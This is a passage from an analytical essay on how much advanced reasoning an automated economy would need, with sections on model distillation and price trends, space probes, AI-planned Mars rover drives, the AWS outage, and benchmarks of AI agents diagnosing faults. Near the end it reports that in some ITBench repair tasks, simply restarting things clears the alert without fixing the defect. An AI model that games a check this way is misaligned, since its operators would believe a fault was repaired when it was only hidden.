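In Garicano's hierarchy, an expert may explain the same thing to 80 workers. With machines, a developer can use the expert's answers to train the cheaper system. This is called *distillation*, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs to give similar answers at a fraction of the cost. The developer would see from referrals where the small model needs help. Each round of training could then move another group of problems from the expert to the small model, and over several rounds the share it solves might rise from 95 to 99 per cent.

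Distillation is one way to produce stored solutions, so the small model may do badly on unfamiliar cases. It may also copy the large model's confident tone along with its answers. Distillation could then reduce the number of hard cases without reducing the number missed, which the table of costs showed to be the less useful improvement.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) grouped models by their scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The price of reaching the highest group of scores fell about 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The researchers suggest that developers of stronger models may rely more on distillation, or on designs that run only part of a model at a time, but they didn't test either explanation.

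### What a fixed capability costs

Cheap systems can also take on more work as computing becomes cheaper and programs become more efficient. An answer that needs an expensive model this year may need only a cheap one in a few years. Estimates of how fast this happens vary enormously, mainly because they measure different prices.

The simplest measure is the price per token, the small piece of text that developers charge for. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The yearly fall in that research ranged from ninefold to nine-hundredfold, depending on the level chosen. These figures are for the cheapest model that reaches a given score.

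In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tried to build something like an official price index by combining 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. He estimated that, for the same capability, the price per token across the whole range of models on sale fell by about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. Leaving out six benchmarks that models may have seen in training lowered his estimates to around 30 per cent.

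The posted prices of existing models fell by only about 7 per cent a year in this period. Nearly all of the decline in the index came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. Half of it came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index didn't fall. A firm may therefore wait a long time for its expert model to become cheaper, but it can save a lot at once by switching models.

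Neither approach counts how many tokens a task takes. Newer models often reason at length before answering, so a task can cost more even when each token costs less. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents' token use on programming tasks varied widely, even between runs of the same task, and that using more tokens didn't lead to more success.

Gundlach and colleagues price a whole benchmark run by multiplying the tokens each model used by their price. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value. They attribute a factor of about three to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Across all models, the cost fell almost half as fast. The software benchmark had only 19 models, so that part of the estimate is much less certain.

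The broadest measure is the cost of completing a task, which Epoch AI estimates has fallen 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, the estimate covers the period since 2023 and uses the cheapest way to reach each level of performance, whatever model and amount of reasoning that takes. He found no clear decline in cost per task in his own data, and he has withdrawn a per-task result from the first version of his paper. But he had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and his data include only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate. He says his data can't be used to test that estimate.

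Suppose, as in the fault reports, that an expert costs 100 times as much as the cheap system. The last column shows how long it would take for the expert's work to cost what the cheap system costs today, if each rate continued:

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall | Time to fall 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | A token at constant capability, across models on sale | 1.7-fold (40 per cent) | About 9 years |
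| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a fixed score, among best-value models | 5- to 10-fold | 2 to 3 years |
| Epoch AI | A completed task, by the cheapest route | 13-fold | Under 2 years |

The most relevant price for escalation is that of the cheapest way to complete a task, since an operator can choose any model and cares about the result. That favours the estimates of faster price declines, although the estimates cover different periods and Zhu warns against using his to forecast. Even his figures for the cheapest capable models show prices falling by only 37 to 57 per cent a year, so the choice of what to measure may not explain the whole disagreement.

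Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running leading models on benchmarks rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. A likely reason, given in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, is that harder tasks often need more steps. As last year's expert work becomes cheap, developers use more computing to tackle problems that nobody could automate before. An expensive top tier of models could therefore last as long as some unsolved problems are worth the cost.

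A small model that works out the cause of an unfamiliar blackout is using advanced cognition, even if it does so for a cent. If it instead recognises the blackout from examples that a larger model solved earlier, it is using a stored solution. Price data would show the same fall in cost in both cases, although every substation would have advanced cognition in the first case and would no longer need it in the second. Falling prices alone therefore don't support the view that advanced cognition would become rare.

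## Expansion into new resources

Escalation works only if a more capable system can answer in time. A substation can refer a strange fault to an expert on the same network within a second, but a mining machine on another world may have to wait much longer. The machine is also more likely to need help, because its makers wrote its procedures for a different place.

Bringing a new resource into use involves finding it, judging whether it is worth having, adapting known methods to it, building the equipment, and keeping that equipment supplied. The amount of advanced cognition this takes depends mostly on how new the resource is. A company opening its fortieth gravel pit in the same valley may need none at any stage. For its first pit on an asteroid, the company would have to rethink even how to dig, because gravel there drifts away when disturbed.

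### Problems too far away to refer

Beren Millidge expects direct problem-solving to be much more common at the edge of a civilisation than at its centre. His example is a *von Neumann probe*, a machine that travels to another star system and builds copies of itself from whatever it finds there. A probe that lands on an asteroid in a distant galaxy can't wait billions of years for advice, so it has to solve its own problems, including some that its makers solved long ago. Even if they gave it a perfect knowledge of physics, the details of the asteroid would be new to it. Millidge compares minds to cells, and these probes to germ cells, which can start a whole new body.

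A radio signal travels at the speed of light, which sets the shortest possible wait for an answer from Earth:

| Where the machine is | Signal time one way | Shortest wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars, when far from Earth | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| The nearest star, 4.2 light years away | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| The Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | 5 million years |

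A distant machine needs advanced cognition of its own only when a problem can't wait for instructions from home. A probe that flew to the nearest star at half the speed of light would take 8.4 years to get there, so its makers might accept another 8.4-year delay while it requested and received instructions. If its drill couldn't cut the local rock, a simple rule could put the probe on standby until they arrived. That rule wouldn't help if a fuel tank were leaking. Waiting also greatly sets back anything that grows quickly. A factory that normally doubles in size every year but stops for 8.4 years ends up at about 1/340 of the size it would otherwise have reached.

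The delay matters less for problems that somebody has already solved, because a probe can take the answers with it. On the figures in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), all the data in the human world would fit into less than three grams of DNA. A future civilisation would have far more data than ours, but it wouldn't need to send everything. This weakens Millidge's point that probes would have to rediscover what their makers know. His point about local details is stronger, because a probe can't carry a description of an asteroid that nobody has examined.

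### A factory that builds itself

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team tried to work out what a factory on the Moon would need to build a copy of itself. The team's design, in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), starts with a 100-ton "seed", very roughly the cargo of four Apollo missions. Robots would spend a year unpacking the seed into a disc-shaped factory 120 metres across, which could then produce 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy.

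Most of the design consists of ordinary industrial jobs. Five paving robots would melt the soil into slabs with focused sunlight. Mining robots would dig a circular pit around the factory, haul the soil in, and use the waste as landfill. A chemical plant would extract the useful elements, and other machines would cast the parts and trim them with lasers. Assembly robots would fit the parts together, inspect the results, and pass them to mobile robots, which would install them as extensions or use them for repairs. A canopy of solar cells would power everything and grow with the factory.

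The team's treatment of raw materials shows how a good design can replace thinking on the spot. Miners on Earth look for the few places where nature has concentrated a metal. A small model trained on thousands of known deposits could help them find similar ones, but it might be misleading on the Moon, because hot water formed many of Earth's ores and the Moon has had very little water. The NASA team avoided most of this problem by designing a factory that could live on ordinary soil. Freitas and Gilbreath's report calculates how much soil from the Moon's dark plains would have to go in for every kilogram of product that came out, if the factory imported nothing:

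| What the product is made of | Number of elements | Kilograms of soil per kilogram of product |
|---|---|---|
| The materials in the lunar factory itself | 18 | 45 |
| A typical mixture of the non-fuel materials people use | 28 | 1,631 |
| The full range of materials used by US industry | 84 | 2,984 |

If only 18 elements were needed, nearly any patch of the plains would do, and prospecting would only require finding level ground. The engineers would do the hard thinking once, when they chose the materials. In all three cases, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil supplies more than 90 per cent of what the product needs. Nearly all the digging is for the last few per cent, so the team considered importing the remainder as "vitamin parts", which might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

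To test whether a design is complete, the team listed eleven kinds of work, from mining and machining to inspection, repair and computer control. For each one, a designer asks whether the factory can do it at all, whether it can do enough of it, and whether it can do it fast enough. Filling one gap may open others. A factory that can't make ball bearings needs a machine to grind them, and that machine has parts of its own. If each part on the list requires an average of *m* new parts, a list of *n* parts grows to

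n / (1 − m)

as long as *m* is less than 1. A list of 1,000 parts would grow to 2,000 if *m* were 0.5 and to 10,000 if it were 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, the list never ends and the factory can't copy itself. Working through such a list takes a great deal of thought, but the engineers would do it before launch, and every later copy would benefit.

The parts of the plan that depend on the site are harder to settle beforehand. A spacecraft would map the landing area in detail, and the robots and their computer would then choose the exact spot, adjusting for anything the map had missed. The seed's memory is estimated at 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. The map takes up 100 billion of those bits, more than a third, and would be useless to a copy built elsewhere. Still, levelling ground from a map is fairly routine. The computer must also respond instantly to emergencies and unexpected events,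 which is a vaguer requirement. *Technology Assessment of Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, a later chapter of the same study, lists "learning and hypothesis formation" among the most important technologies for the missions that NASA hoped to fly between 2000 and 2010.

The team also considered less independent versions of the factory, in which workers on Earth could operate it by remote control, or the computer on the Moon could handle ordinary work while people supervised. This form of escalation is practical because an answer from Earth takes less than three seconds. The same design at another star would need either a much larger stock of procedures or something on site that could think.

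### Expanding without thought

Living things have been expanding into new places for billions of years, mostly without thinking. A bacterium that lands on fresh food uses the same chemistry as its parent, and its descendants may cover the food within days. European rabbits spread across most of Australia, without planning to, within about seventy years of their release in 1859.

John von Neumann, the mathematician the probes are named after, showed that a machine could reproduce in a similarly thoughtless way. He imagined one floating in a sea of spare parts. The machine follows a tape of instructions. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the right one, and throws it back if it isn't. Once it has assembled a duplicate, it copies the tape into the new machine. According to Freitas and Gilbreath's report, it does all this "without really understanding what it is doing". But it depends on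 surroundings that supply exactly the parts it needs.

Rabbits could spread across Australia because it had grass, mild winters and few predators. On an ice sheet, they would have starved. Many species that people carry to new places die out there, and we tend to hear only about the ones that become pests. The example shows that expansion doesn't require thought where new places resemble old ones, but not that any particular species or factory design would succeed in a truly different place.

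Much of space may be repetitive enough for probes to mine it without advanced cognition. If a million asteroids consist of a few types of rock, a civilisation could develop one mining method for each type, and a small model might be able to recognise which type a probe had landed on. However, some asteroids may look like a familiar type and not be one. The probe could recover from a broken drill bit by trying another method, but the mission would fail if the asteroid were a loose pile of rubble that collapsed around the only drill.

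Where conditions don't repeat, an economy could still make many cheap attempts instead of thinking. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. If a tiny seed costs 1 to send and takes hold once in 1,000 attempts, a success costs 1,000 on average. Careful planning might raise the chance to 90 per cent, but if it added 5,000 to the cost of every attempt, it would be a waste, because a success would then cost about 5,600. For a factory that costs 100,000 to send and works once in ten attempts, a success costs a million on average without planning. The same planning at the same price would reduce that to about 117,000.

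Blind attempts are therefore a good substitute for thought when each one is small and expendable, and when there is time to repeat them. At half the speed of light, a probe takes 8.4 years to reach the nearest star, and its report takes 4.2 years to come back. Ten attempts in a row would take 126 years, even if each failure were obvious as soon as the probe arrived. Sending all ten at once avoids the wait, but then nobody can use one failure to improve the next attempt. Even with attempts in sequence, a probe's makers learn almost nothing if it fails without reporting, which is the weakness of the slow outer process that Gwern Branwen describes.

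Some failures also spoil the resource for everyone. A settlement that pumps brine into its only source of fresh water can't try again with a different pump. Bacteria can tolerate billions of deaths because other bacteria can usually use whatever the dead leave behind. The ability to model consequences in advance is more useful when there are fewer resources and mistakes do more damage.

### One design for every galaxy

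Armstrong and Sandberg make one of the most extreme proposals for self-replicating machines. They argue that a civilisation able to spread between stars could also spread between galaxies with little extra effort, which would make Fermi's paradox more puzzling. Their main design is a replicator weighing 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They also consider a 500-ton replicator as a cautious upper limit.

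The plan begins with robots taking the planet Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The power from each batch of collectors helps to dig up material for the next, and although each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit, the whole planet is gone in about 31 years. Six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to launch a 30-gram replicator, along with its fuel and equipment, to every reachable galaxy:

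| Launch speed, as a share of the speed of light | Galaxies within reach | Probes sent to each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 116 million | 2 |
| 80 per cent | 762 million | 2 |
| 99 per cent | 4.13 billion | 40 |

A replicator that reached another galaxy would land, multiply, build its own collectors, and send more replicators to the galaxy's other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs only two or three generations of replicators to reach nearly every star, whereas most plans for colonising space involve many short hops. The design would therefore have few chances to change along the way. It could also rarely be improved through experience, because all the probes would leave Earth's neighbourhood before any had settled another galaxy.

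The spare probes are there to allow for collisions with dust. On the longest journeys at 99 per cent of the speed of light, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about one in 31 would survive. If those losses are independent, sending 40 gives

1 − (1 − 1/31)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.73

or a 73 per cent chance that at least one arrives. The chance is better for the many galaxies that are closer. But extra copies are a much weaker protection against a flaw in the design. If the replicator can't extract metal from the kind of rock it finds, all 40 have the same problem.

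For that situation they rely on the replicator's AI. They assume that any task that can be performed can be automated, and that people will eventually be able to build AI, since nature has already produced intelligence. The paper therefore doesn't show whether a replicator could manage without advanced cognition. It does suggest that carrying some might take very few resources. If an AI adds only a few grams to a probe that weighs 15 tons at launch, there is little reason to leave it out, even if only one probe in a million ever needs it. An expanding economy might then put advanced cognition into every probe and hardly ever use it.

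Millidge also expects an advanced civilisation to think mostly about its internal affairs and to devote only a tiny part of its thinking to physically expanding and colonising space. His argument that probes must think for themselves is therefore compatible with the rarity view.

### Driving on Mars

Mars is the best present-day example of machines working in unfamiliar territory despite a communication delay. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the Perseverance rover there, can only send it a plan and see the results later. For 28 years, over several missions, people had planned the rovers' routes by choosing *waypoints*, places where a rover starts on a new set of instructions. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed waypoints that an AI model had chosen, driving 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes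 First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026).

The model was Anthropic's Claude, which did its planning on Earth. According to *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the developer's own account, JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude studied orbital images, joined ten-metre segments into a route, and then criticised and revised its work. After running the commands through a simulation that modelled more than 500,000 variables, the engineers made only minor changes. They divided the route more precisely at one narrow corridor, where ground-level photographs that Claude hadn't seen showed the sand ripples beside it more clearly. They estimate that Claude could halve their planning time.

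This is good evidence that a machine can take over a job that used to need trained people, but weaker evidence about how much advanced cognition the job needs. The ground was new, but Claude could draw on long experience of similar ground, and people and a simulator could catch its mistakes. Claude also worked on Earth, so the drives didn't test whether such a model could cope when no one was near enough to help.

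Much simpler software, the rover's AutoNav system, already did most of the detailed steering by finding a way around obstacles between waypoints. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that AutoNav evaluated 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres that the rover covered in its first Martian year. Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously* quotes a more recent NASA figure of more than 90 per cent. According to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*, AutoNav took the rover through a boulder field about half a kilometre wide in roughly a third of the time that earlier rovers would have needed. People had chosen only the general route. The rover also made its longest single-day drive, 411.7 metres, before Claude's routes, on 19 June 2025 according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance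 Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025).

AutoNav's path planner, ENav, works by brute force. In the version described in *MLNav* (2022), it considers 14 ways for the rover to turn on the spot, then 11 curves of three metres each, then another 11. That makes

14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694

possible paths, covering about the next six metres. ENav solves the problem directly but without advanced cognition, much as a satellite-navigation program does, because its programmers have already told it what counts as a hazard. If it replanned every three metres, it would have considered about 250,000 paths over the two December drives. Claude's route for the same distance had about 46 segments.

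The planner judges ground mainly by its shape. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that wheels may slip or sink on ground whose shape looks safe. In 2009 the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap and never got out. The paper proposes supplementing the existing planner with another fairly narrow system, a model trained to judge from images how easily a rover could cross the ground. *MLNav* likewise used a small learned model to guide ENav's search. In simulations, this made the search more efficient without noticeably changing how often the rover reached its goal.

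The rover already uses something like the hierarchy that economists describe in firms. Software that needs little computing power handles the next few metres, a person or a large model handles the next few hundred, and the scientists decide which rocks are worth visiting. JPL hasn't left more of this to trial and error because there is only one Perseverance, and nobody can pull it out of the sand if it gets stuck. If rovers cost as little as Armstrong and Sandberg's replicators, JPL could send a thousand across the crater with ENav alone and accept the losses.

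### Whether expansion would end

The amount of unfamiliar territory also depends on how fast an economy can spread. If probes travel outwards from one star at a constant speed, the volume within reach after *t* years is proportional to *t*³. It therefore grows at a yearly rate of

3/t

After 1,000 years the volume is growing by 0.3 per cent a year, and after 10,000 years by 0.03 per cent. New territory alone could sustain the 20 per cent annual growth in compute in Restrepo's example only until year 15. After that, the economy would need to get more out of the territory it already had.

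As the economy expands through space, its frontier becomes a smaller share of the whole, as in Millidge's sphere of knowledge, except that physical space really does have three dimensions. In year 1,000, only about 3 per cent of the volume within reach would have been added during the previous decade. The number of stars reached each year would still be rising. At half the speed of light, the probes could have travelled 500 light years. If there is about one star for every 250 cubic light years, as there is near the Sun, they would have reached about two million stars and would be reaching another 6,000 or so each year. If every new system posed a new problem, there would be plenty of work for advanced cognition, but if only one in a thousand did, there would be about six cases a year in an economy of two million stars.

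For those six cases, a probe could send its question to the nearest settled star, perhaps five light years behind it, and have an answer in ten years instead of waiting a thousand for one from Earth. Solutions would also spread outwards, but new probes would often encounter a problem before a solution from elsewhere reached them.

Expansion at this rate can't continue forever. The galaxy's disc is only about a thousand light years thick, so once the sphere outgrows it, the sphere grows mostly along the disc and the rate falls to about 2/*t*. The universe's expansion is also accelerating, which puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Even at 99 per cent of the speed of light, Armstrong and Sandberg's probes could reach only about four billion galaxies, and expansion into new galaxies would end once the last probe arrived.

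Smaller territories fill up much sooner. Freitas and Gilbreath's report estimates that three billion lunar factories would cover the surface of the Moon. If the number doubled every year, one factory would become three billion in about 32 years. Growth would probably slow before then, because factories in the middle of the field would have no room for copies and would need supplies from the edge.

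An economy that had run out of room could still turn to poorer materials and more difficult methods. This might take far more work. In the NASA figures, the last few per cent of self-sufficiency can require hundreds of times as much soil as the first 90 per cent. But this expansion happens inside settled territory, where help is close and a new method can spread quickly to every factory that needs it.

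## Diagnosing rare failures in optimised infrastructure

Some faults will be unfamiliar even in settled areas, where help may be nearby and records may go back many years. Engineers fix the most common faults first, so the remaining ones become increasingly unusual.

Suppose a grid has 1,000 faults a year, 900 of common kinds and 100 of rare ones. Its engineers work out what causes the common faults and prevent 99 per cent of them. The grid now has nine common faults a year and 100 rare ones. Rare faults have risen from 10 per cent of the total to 92 per cent, although their number has not changed.

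The grid now fails about a ninth as often as it used to, but the amount of hard diagnosis is the same. The average fault is much harder to diagnose, so an engineer who joins at this point may think the grid has become more mysterious. The share of *faults* that need advanced cognition can therefore rise while the share of all the grid's *decisions* that need it stays tiny.

### Protection against the expected

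Preventing common faults may also create new ones, which the example doesn't account for. Carlson and Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that engineering and evolution both produce systems that perform very well and withstand the disturbances they have adapted to, but are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances.

The standard example is a forest whose owner wants as many trees as possible but has to leave gaps as firebreaks. Suppose the forest covers 100 hectares, a fire burns the whole plot it starts in, and 99 per cent of sparks land in the eastern half. The owner divides the eastern half into 50 plots of one hectare and leaves the western half as a single block. The average fire then burns

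0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.49 hectares

If the forest were divided into 51 equal plots, the average fire would burn 1.96 hectares, so the owner's design reduces losses by about a quarter. But if the climate changes and sparks start landing evenly on both halves, the average fire under the owner's design burns 25.5 hectares, 13 times as much as with equal plots.

Carlson and Doyle find that trading output against risk in this way generally leads to heavy tails, so very large failures are much more common than a bell curve would predict. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) gives the example of the internet's servers, which cope easily with swings in traffic but are highly sensitive to bugs in the network software.

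Designers can avoid some of this fragility. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, a reply to Carlson and Doyle, analyses the same forest model and finds that designing to avoid total ruin produces a more robust forest than only maximising the average yield. The forest's owner could move a few firebreaks to the western half and accept slightly larger losses in normal years. Competition makes this harder, because a cautious owner earns less than a reckless one until something unexpected happens.

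In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to human operators. The operators have to take over when something goes badly wrong, using skills that have faded from lack of practice. Simulator training only partly solves this, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

An AI operator would avoid part of this problem because it could keep a skill for fifty years without practising it. But nobody could train it on a kind of fault that had never happened.

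### Confirming a repair

Random faults are also hard for a statistical reason. Suppose a relay fails to open its breaker once in every 10,000 operations, and an engineer replaces a component that might be responsible. If the replacement made no difference, the relay would still pass *n* tests in a row with probability

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If a faulty relay fails in about one of every 10,000 tests, an engineer needs about 30,000 tests in a row without a failure to confirm the repair at 95 per cent confidence. At one test a minute, that takes three weeks. If the fault can occur only when the relay starts up each morning, it takes 82 years.

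As long as clean tests are the only evidence, an AI system that thought of the right repair in a second would have to run as many of them as an engineer who took a year. Cleverness can reduce the number by making the tests more informative. If the investigator works out that the relay sticks only when it is cold and damp, and can recreate conditions in which it sticks one time in ten, 29 clean tests are enough.

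An operator can also estimate how often to expect a fault of an entirely new kind. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during their wartime codebreaking, requires only the number of incidents on record, *N*, and the number of kinds that occur exactly once, *n*₁. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about

n₁ / N

If the grid's records contain 10,000 incidents, and 400 kinds of fault occur only once in them, the chance that the next incident will be of a kind not yet recorded is about 4 per cent. This is because, if each incident were removed in turn and compared with the rest, 400 of the 10,000 would have no match.

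The estimate assumes that future incidents will come from the same mix as past ones, which may stop being true as soon as the operator installs new software. It also depends on how finely the operator sorts incidents. If every stuck relay counts as the same kind of fault, new kinds will be uncommon, but if each combination of relay, temperature and load counts separately, nearly every incident will be new. A new kind of fault also may not need a new response, and a restart could be enough for most of the 4 per cent.

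### Repairs that need no diagnosis

A fault that is rare for one machine may be common across a large fleet. Suppose a fault strikes a given transformer once in 10,000 years. On a grid with 100 transformers, it would occur about once a century. An economy with a million identical transformers would see 100 cases a year, which might be enough to train a small model to recognise the fault. Pooling records also makes it faster to confirm that a repair works. If all million transformers receive the repair, they would accumulate 30,000 transformer-years of service in 11 days.

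This is a strong argument for the rarity view, but it applies only to things that exist in large numbers and whose owners share their records. The software that coordinates a continent's power supply, for example, may exist in just one copy.

Operators can also fix faults without finding the cause. Restarting a program returns it to a known state, which clears many faults that arise from unlucky timing. Replacing a part works whether or not anybody knows what was wrong with it. If a new part costs 20,000 and an investigation costs 50,000, replacing the part is usually cheaper.

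However, a restart can hide a fault without removing it. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on simulated outages, discusses an earlier IBM test called ITBench. In 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems, a program that just keeps restarting things can clear the alert without fixing the defect. A hidden defect may do no harm for years, or it may be one of the unrecognised hard cases that cost far more than a referral.

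With redundancy, the system keeps running while one of its units is broken. Suppose a grid has three control computers, any one of which can do the job, and each fails on one occasion in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail at once is

(1/1,000)³ = 1 in a billion

Now suppose that 5 per cent of failures have a cause that affects all three computers, such as a flood or a software bug. The chance becomes about

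0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 20,000

which is 50,000 times higher. A fourth identical computer would hardly change it, and by Ashby's law, extra copies of the same controller don't add any new responses. The operator can do better by reducing the causes that the computers share, for example by buying them from different makers and putting them in different buildings. If this lowered the shared proportion from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance would fall to about 1 in 100,000. But the operator first has to know what the computers have in common, and this may not become clear until they all fail together.

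### The AWS outage of October 2025

Redundant units can also cause a failure by interfering with each other, as happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, on the night of 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes in detail what went wrong at its data centres in northern Virginia.

Many AWS services depend on a database called DynamoDB. Programs find the database by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. The machines behind the name change constantly, so AWS updates the DNS records automatically. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan for directing traffic to those machines. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently in different places and apply the plans, so that updates can continue if one copy breaks. On that night, they failed in the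 following way:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, started applying it, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the newer plan with its own old one. Its earlier check was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor, which was clearing away very old plans, deleted the plan that the slow one had just applied.

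At 11:48 p.m., every address for the database disappeared. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan. Each Enactor had followed its own rules, but the automation couldn't undo the result, so people had to intervene.

AWS's engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and had restored all the records by 2:25 a.m. But the program that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one, and it needs DynamoDB to keep those leases active. By 2:25, leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew so many leases at once that its attempts timed out. It then queued further attempts, which kept it overloaded.

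AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. The engineers tried several remedies, taking care not to make things worse. At 4:14 a.m., they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which cleared the queues. The program had renewed all its leases by 5:28 a.m.

The backlog caused a third problem. New servers went into service before their network settings had reached them, so they failed some health checks and passed others. The system automatically removed equipment that failed a check, and it began removing equipment that worked. The engineers turned off automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. AWS puts the end of the event at 2:20 p.m., about fourteen and a half hours after it began. According to heise online's *AWS Outage*, the failure also crippled the messaging service Signal for hours.

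Most of the remedies, such as restarting a machine or limiting a queue, were simple enough for a less capable system or a prewritten rule. It was harder to work out which machines to restart and to realise that an automatic safeguard had started making things worse. Afterwards, AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the flaw. It also planned new tests and automatic limits, including one on how much capacity a failed health check can remove. These stored solutions should help with a similar collapse, but may be much less useful against a different chain of failures.

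The outage is good evidence that a highly automated system can still need somebody to think, though not necessarily a person. A sufficiently capable AI system could have made the same diagnosis. The outage is also a single case that became well known because it was so disruptive. The same automation had presumably made an enormous number of updates that nobody had to think about.

### Processors that give wrong answers

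One of the smaller failures that night affected the website where AWS customers ask for help. The website was designed to bypass an account-data system if it failed to respond successfully. During the outage, the account-data system did respond, but with invalid data, and the website locked out legitimate customers.

A processor that gives wrong answers is even harder to deal with. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar et al., 2021) describes cases of *silent data corruption* at Facebook, in which a processor gets a calculation wrong and its error-reporting circuits record nothing. The wrong result spreads through other software and eventually causes a problem in an application, such as lost data. An engineer who inspects the application may find nothing wrong with its code. Dixit and colleagues say debugging such errors can take months of engineers' time.

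Suppose a defective processor multiplies nearly every pair of numbers correctly but gets one particular pair wrong. Restarting the program may seem to fix the fault if the program moves to a different processor, but the defective one is still in use. The simpler system that receives the wrong answer won't escalate the problem, because it has no sign that anything is wrong.

Once somebody has recognised the problem, however, less capable systems can do much of the remaining work. Facebook has run a large library of tests across hundreds of thousands of machines. A fixed program can run a calculation with a known answer and flag any processor that gets it wrong. For important work, a system could run each calculation on three processors and use the majority answer. This would triple the amount of computation, but nobody would need to know why one processor was wrong.

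A test library can't cover every case, because there are about 3 × 10³⁸ ways to pair two 64-bit numbers, and a defect might also depend on temperature or on what the processor did just before. Dixit and colleagues conclude that operators need more resilient hardware, ways to detect errors in machines in use, and fault-tolerant software.

### How well AI agents find root causes

Several benchmarks test whether AI agents can diagnose failures in software. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) contains 335 failures from three business systems and 68 gigabytes of records. The agent has to identify the root cause, which can mean naming the component that failed, when it failed and why. In January 2025, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 11.34 per cent of cases completely right.

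Scores have improved a lot since then. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, cite a system that got about 40 per cent of cases right for the bank in the dataset, 34 per cent for the online market and 47 per cent for the telecoms company. *DataTrace* (November 2026) still described strong models as resolving well under half of the cases.

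Much of that improvement came from stored knowledge. The system that Gopal and Krishnan cite scored only about 13, 10 and 16 per cent without its knowledge base. They tested the effect of stored knowledge themselves on two deployments of the market software, using fixed thresholds to pick out unusual readings and GPT-5.2 to diagnose the fault. Rules extracted from past cases on the first deployment raised the share of fully correct answers on the second from 14.1 to 35.9 per cent, while handwritten rules raised it to only 24.4 per cent. Removing a five-step reasoning procedure from the model's instructions didn't lower the score, and may have raised it.

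These results support the rarity view for faults that recur. The two deployments had the same layout and the same types of fault, so the rules didn't have to cover anything really new. Someone also had to supply the correct diagnoses before a program could extract the rules. Most OpenRCA cases aren't rare failures either. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) counts 28 categories of root cause among the 335 cases, an average of about 12 per category.

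*ITBench* (Jha, 2025) tested agents on a range of IT jobs, and they resolved 11.4 per cent of the outage scenarios. In a later version, *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026), the agent gets a saved snapshot of a failing system and must identify the components that caused the failure. An agent that misses any of the real causes scores zero, and one that finds them all loses marks for each component it wrongly blames. The best score at the launch in May 2026 was 47 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.7. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. The tasks and scoring differ from those of the original test, so the rise from 11.4 per cent overstates the progress.

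Longer investigations didn't produce better answers. At launch, GPT-5.5 took an average of 31 steps and scored 46 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 steps and scored 30 per cent. Models that kept investigating tended to add symptoms to their list of causes.

In SREGym, agents have to diagnose a fault in a running system and then repair it. Clark and colleagues compared problems taken from earlier benchmarks with types of failure that those benchmarks lacked, such as disk errors and several faults at once. The table shows how often agents got both the diagnosis and the repair right:

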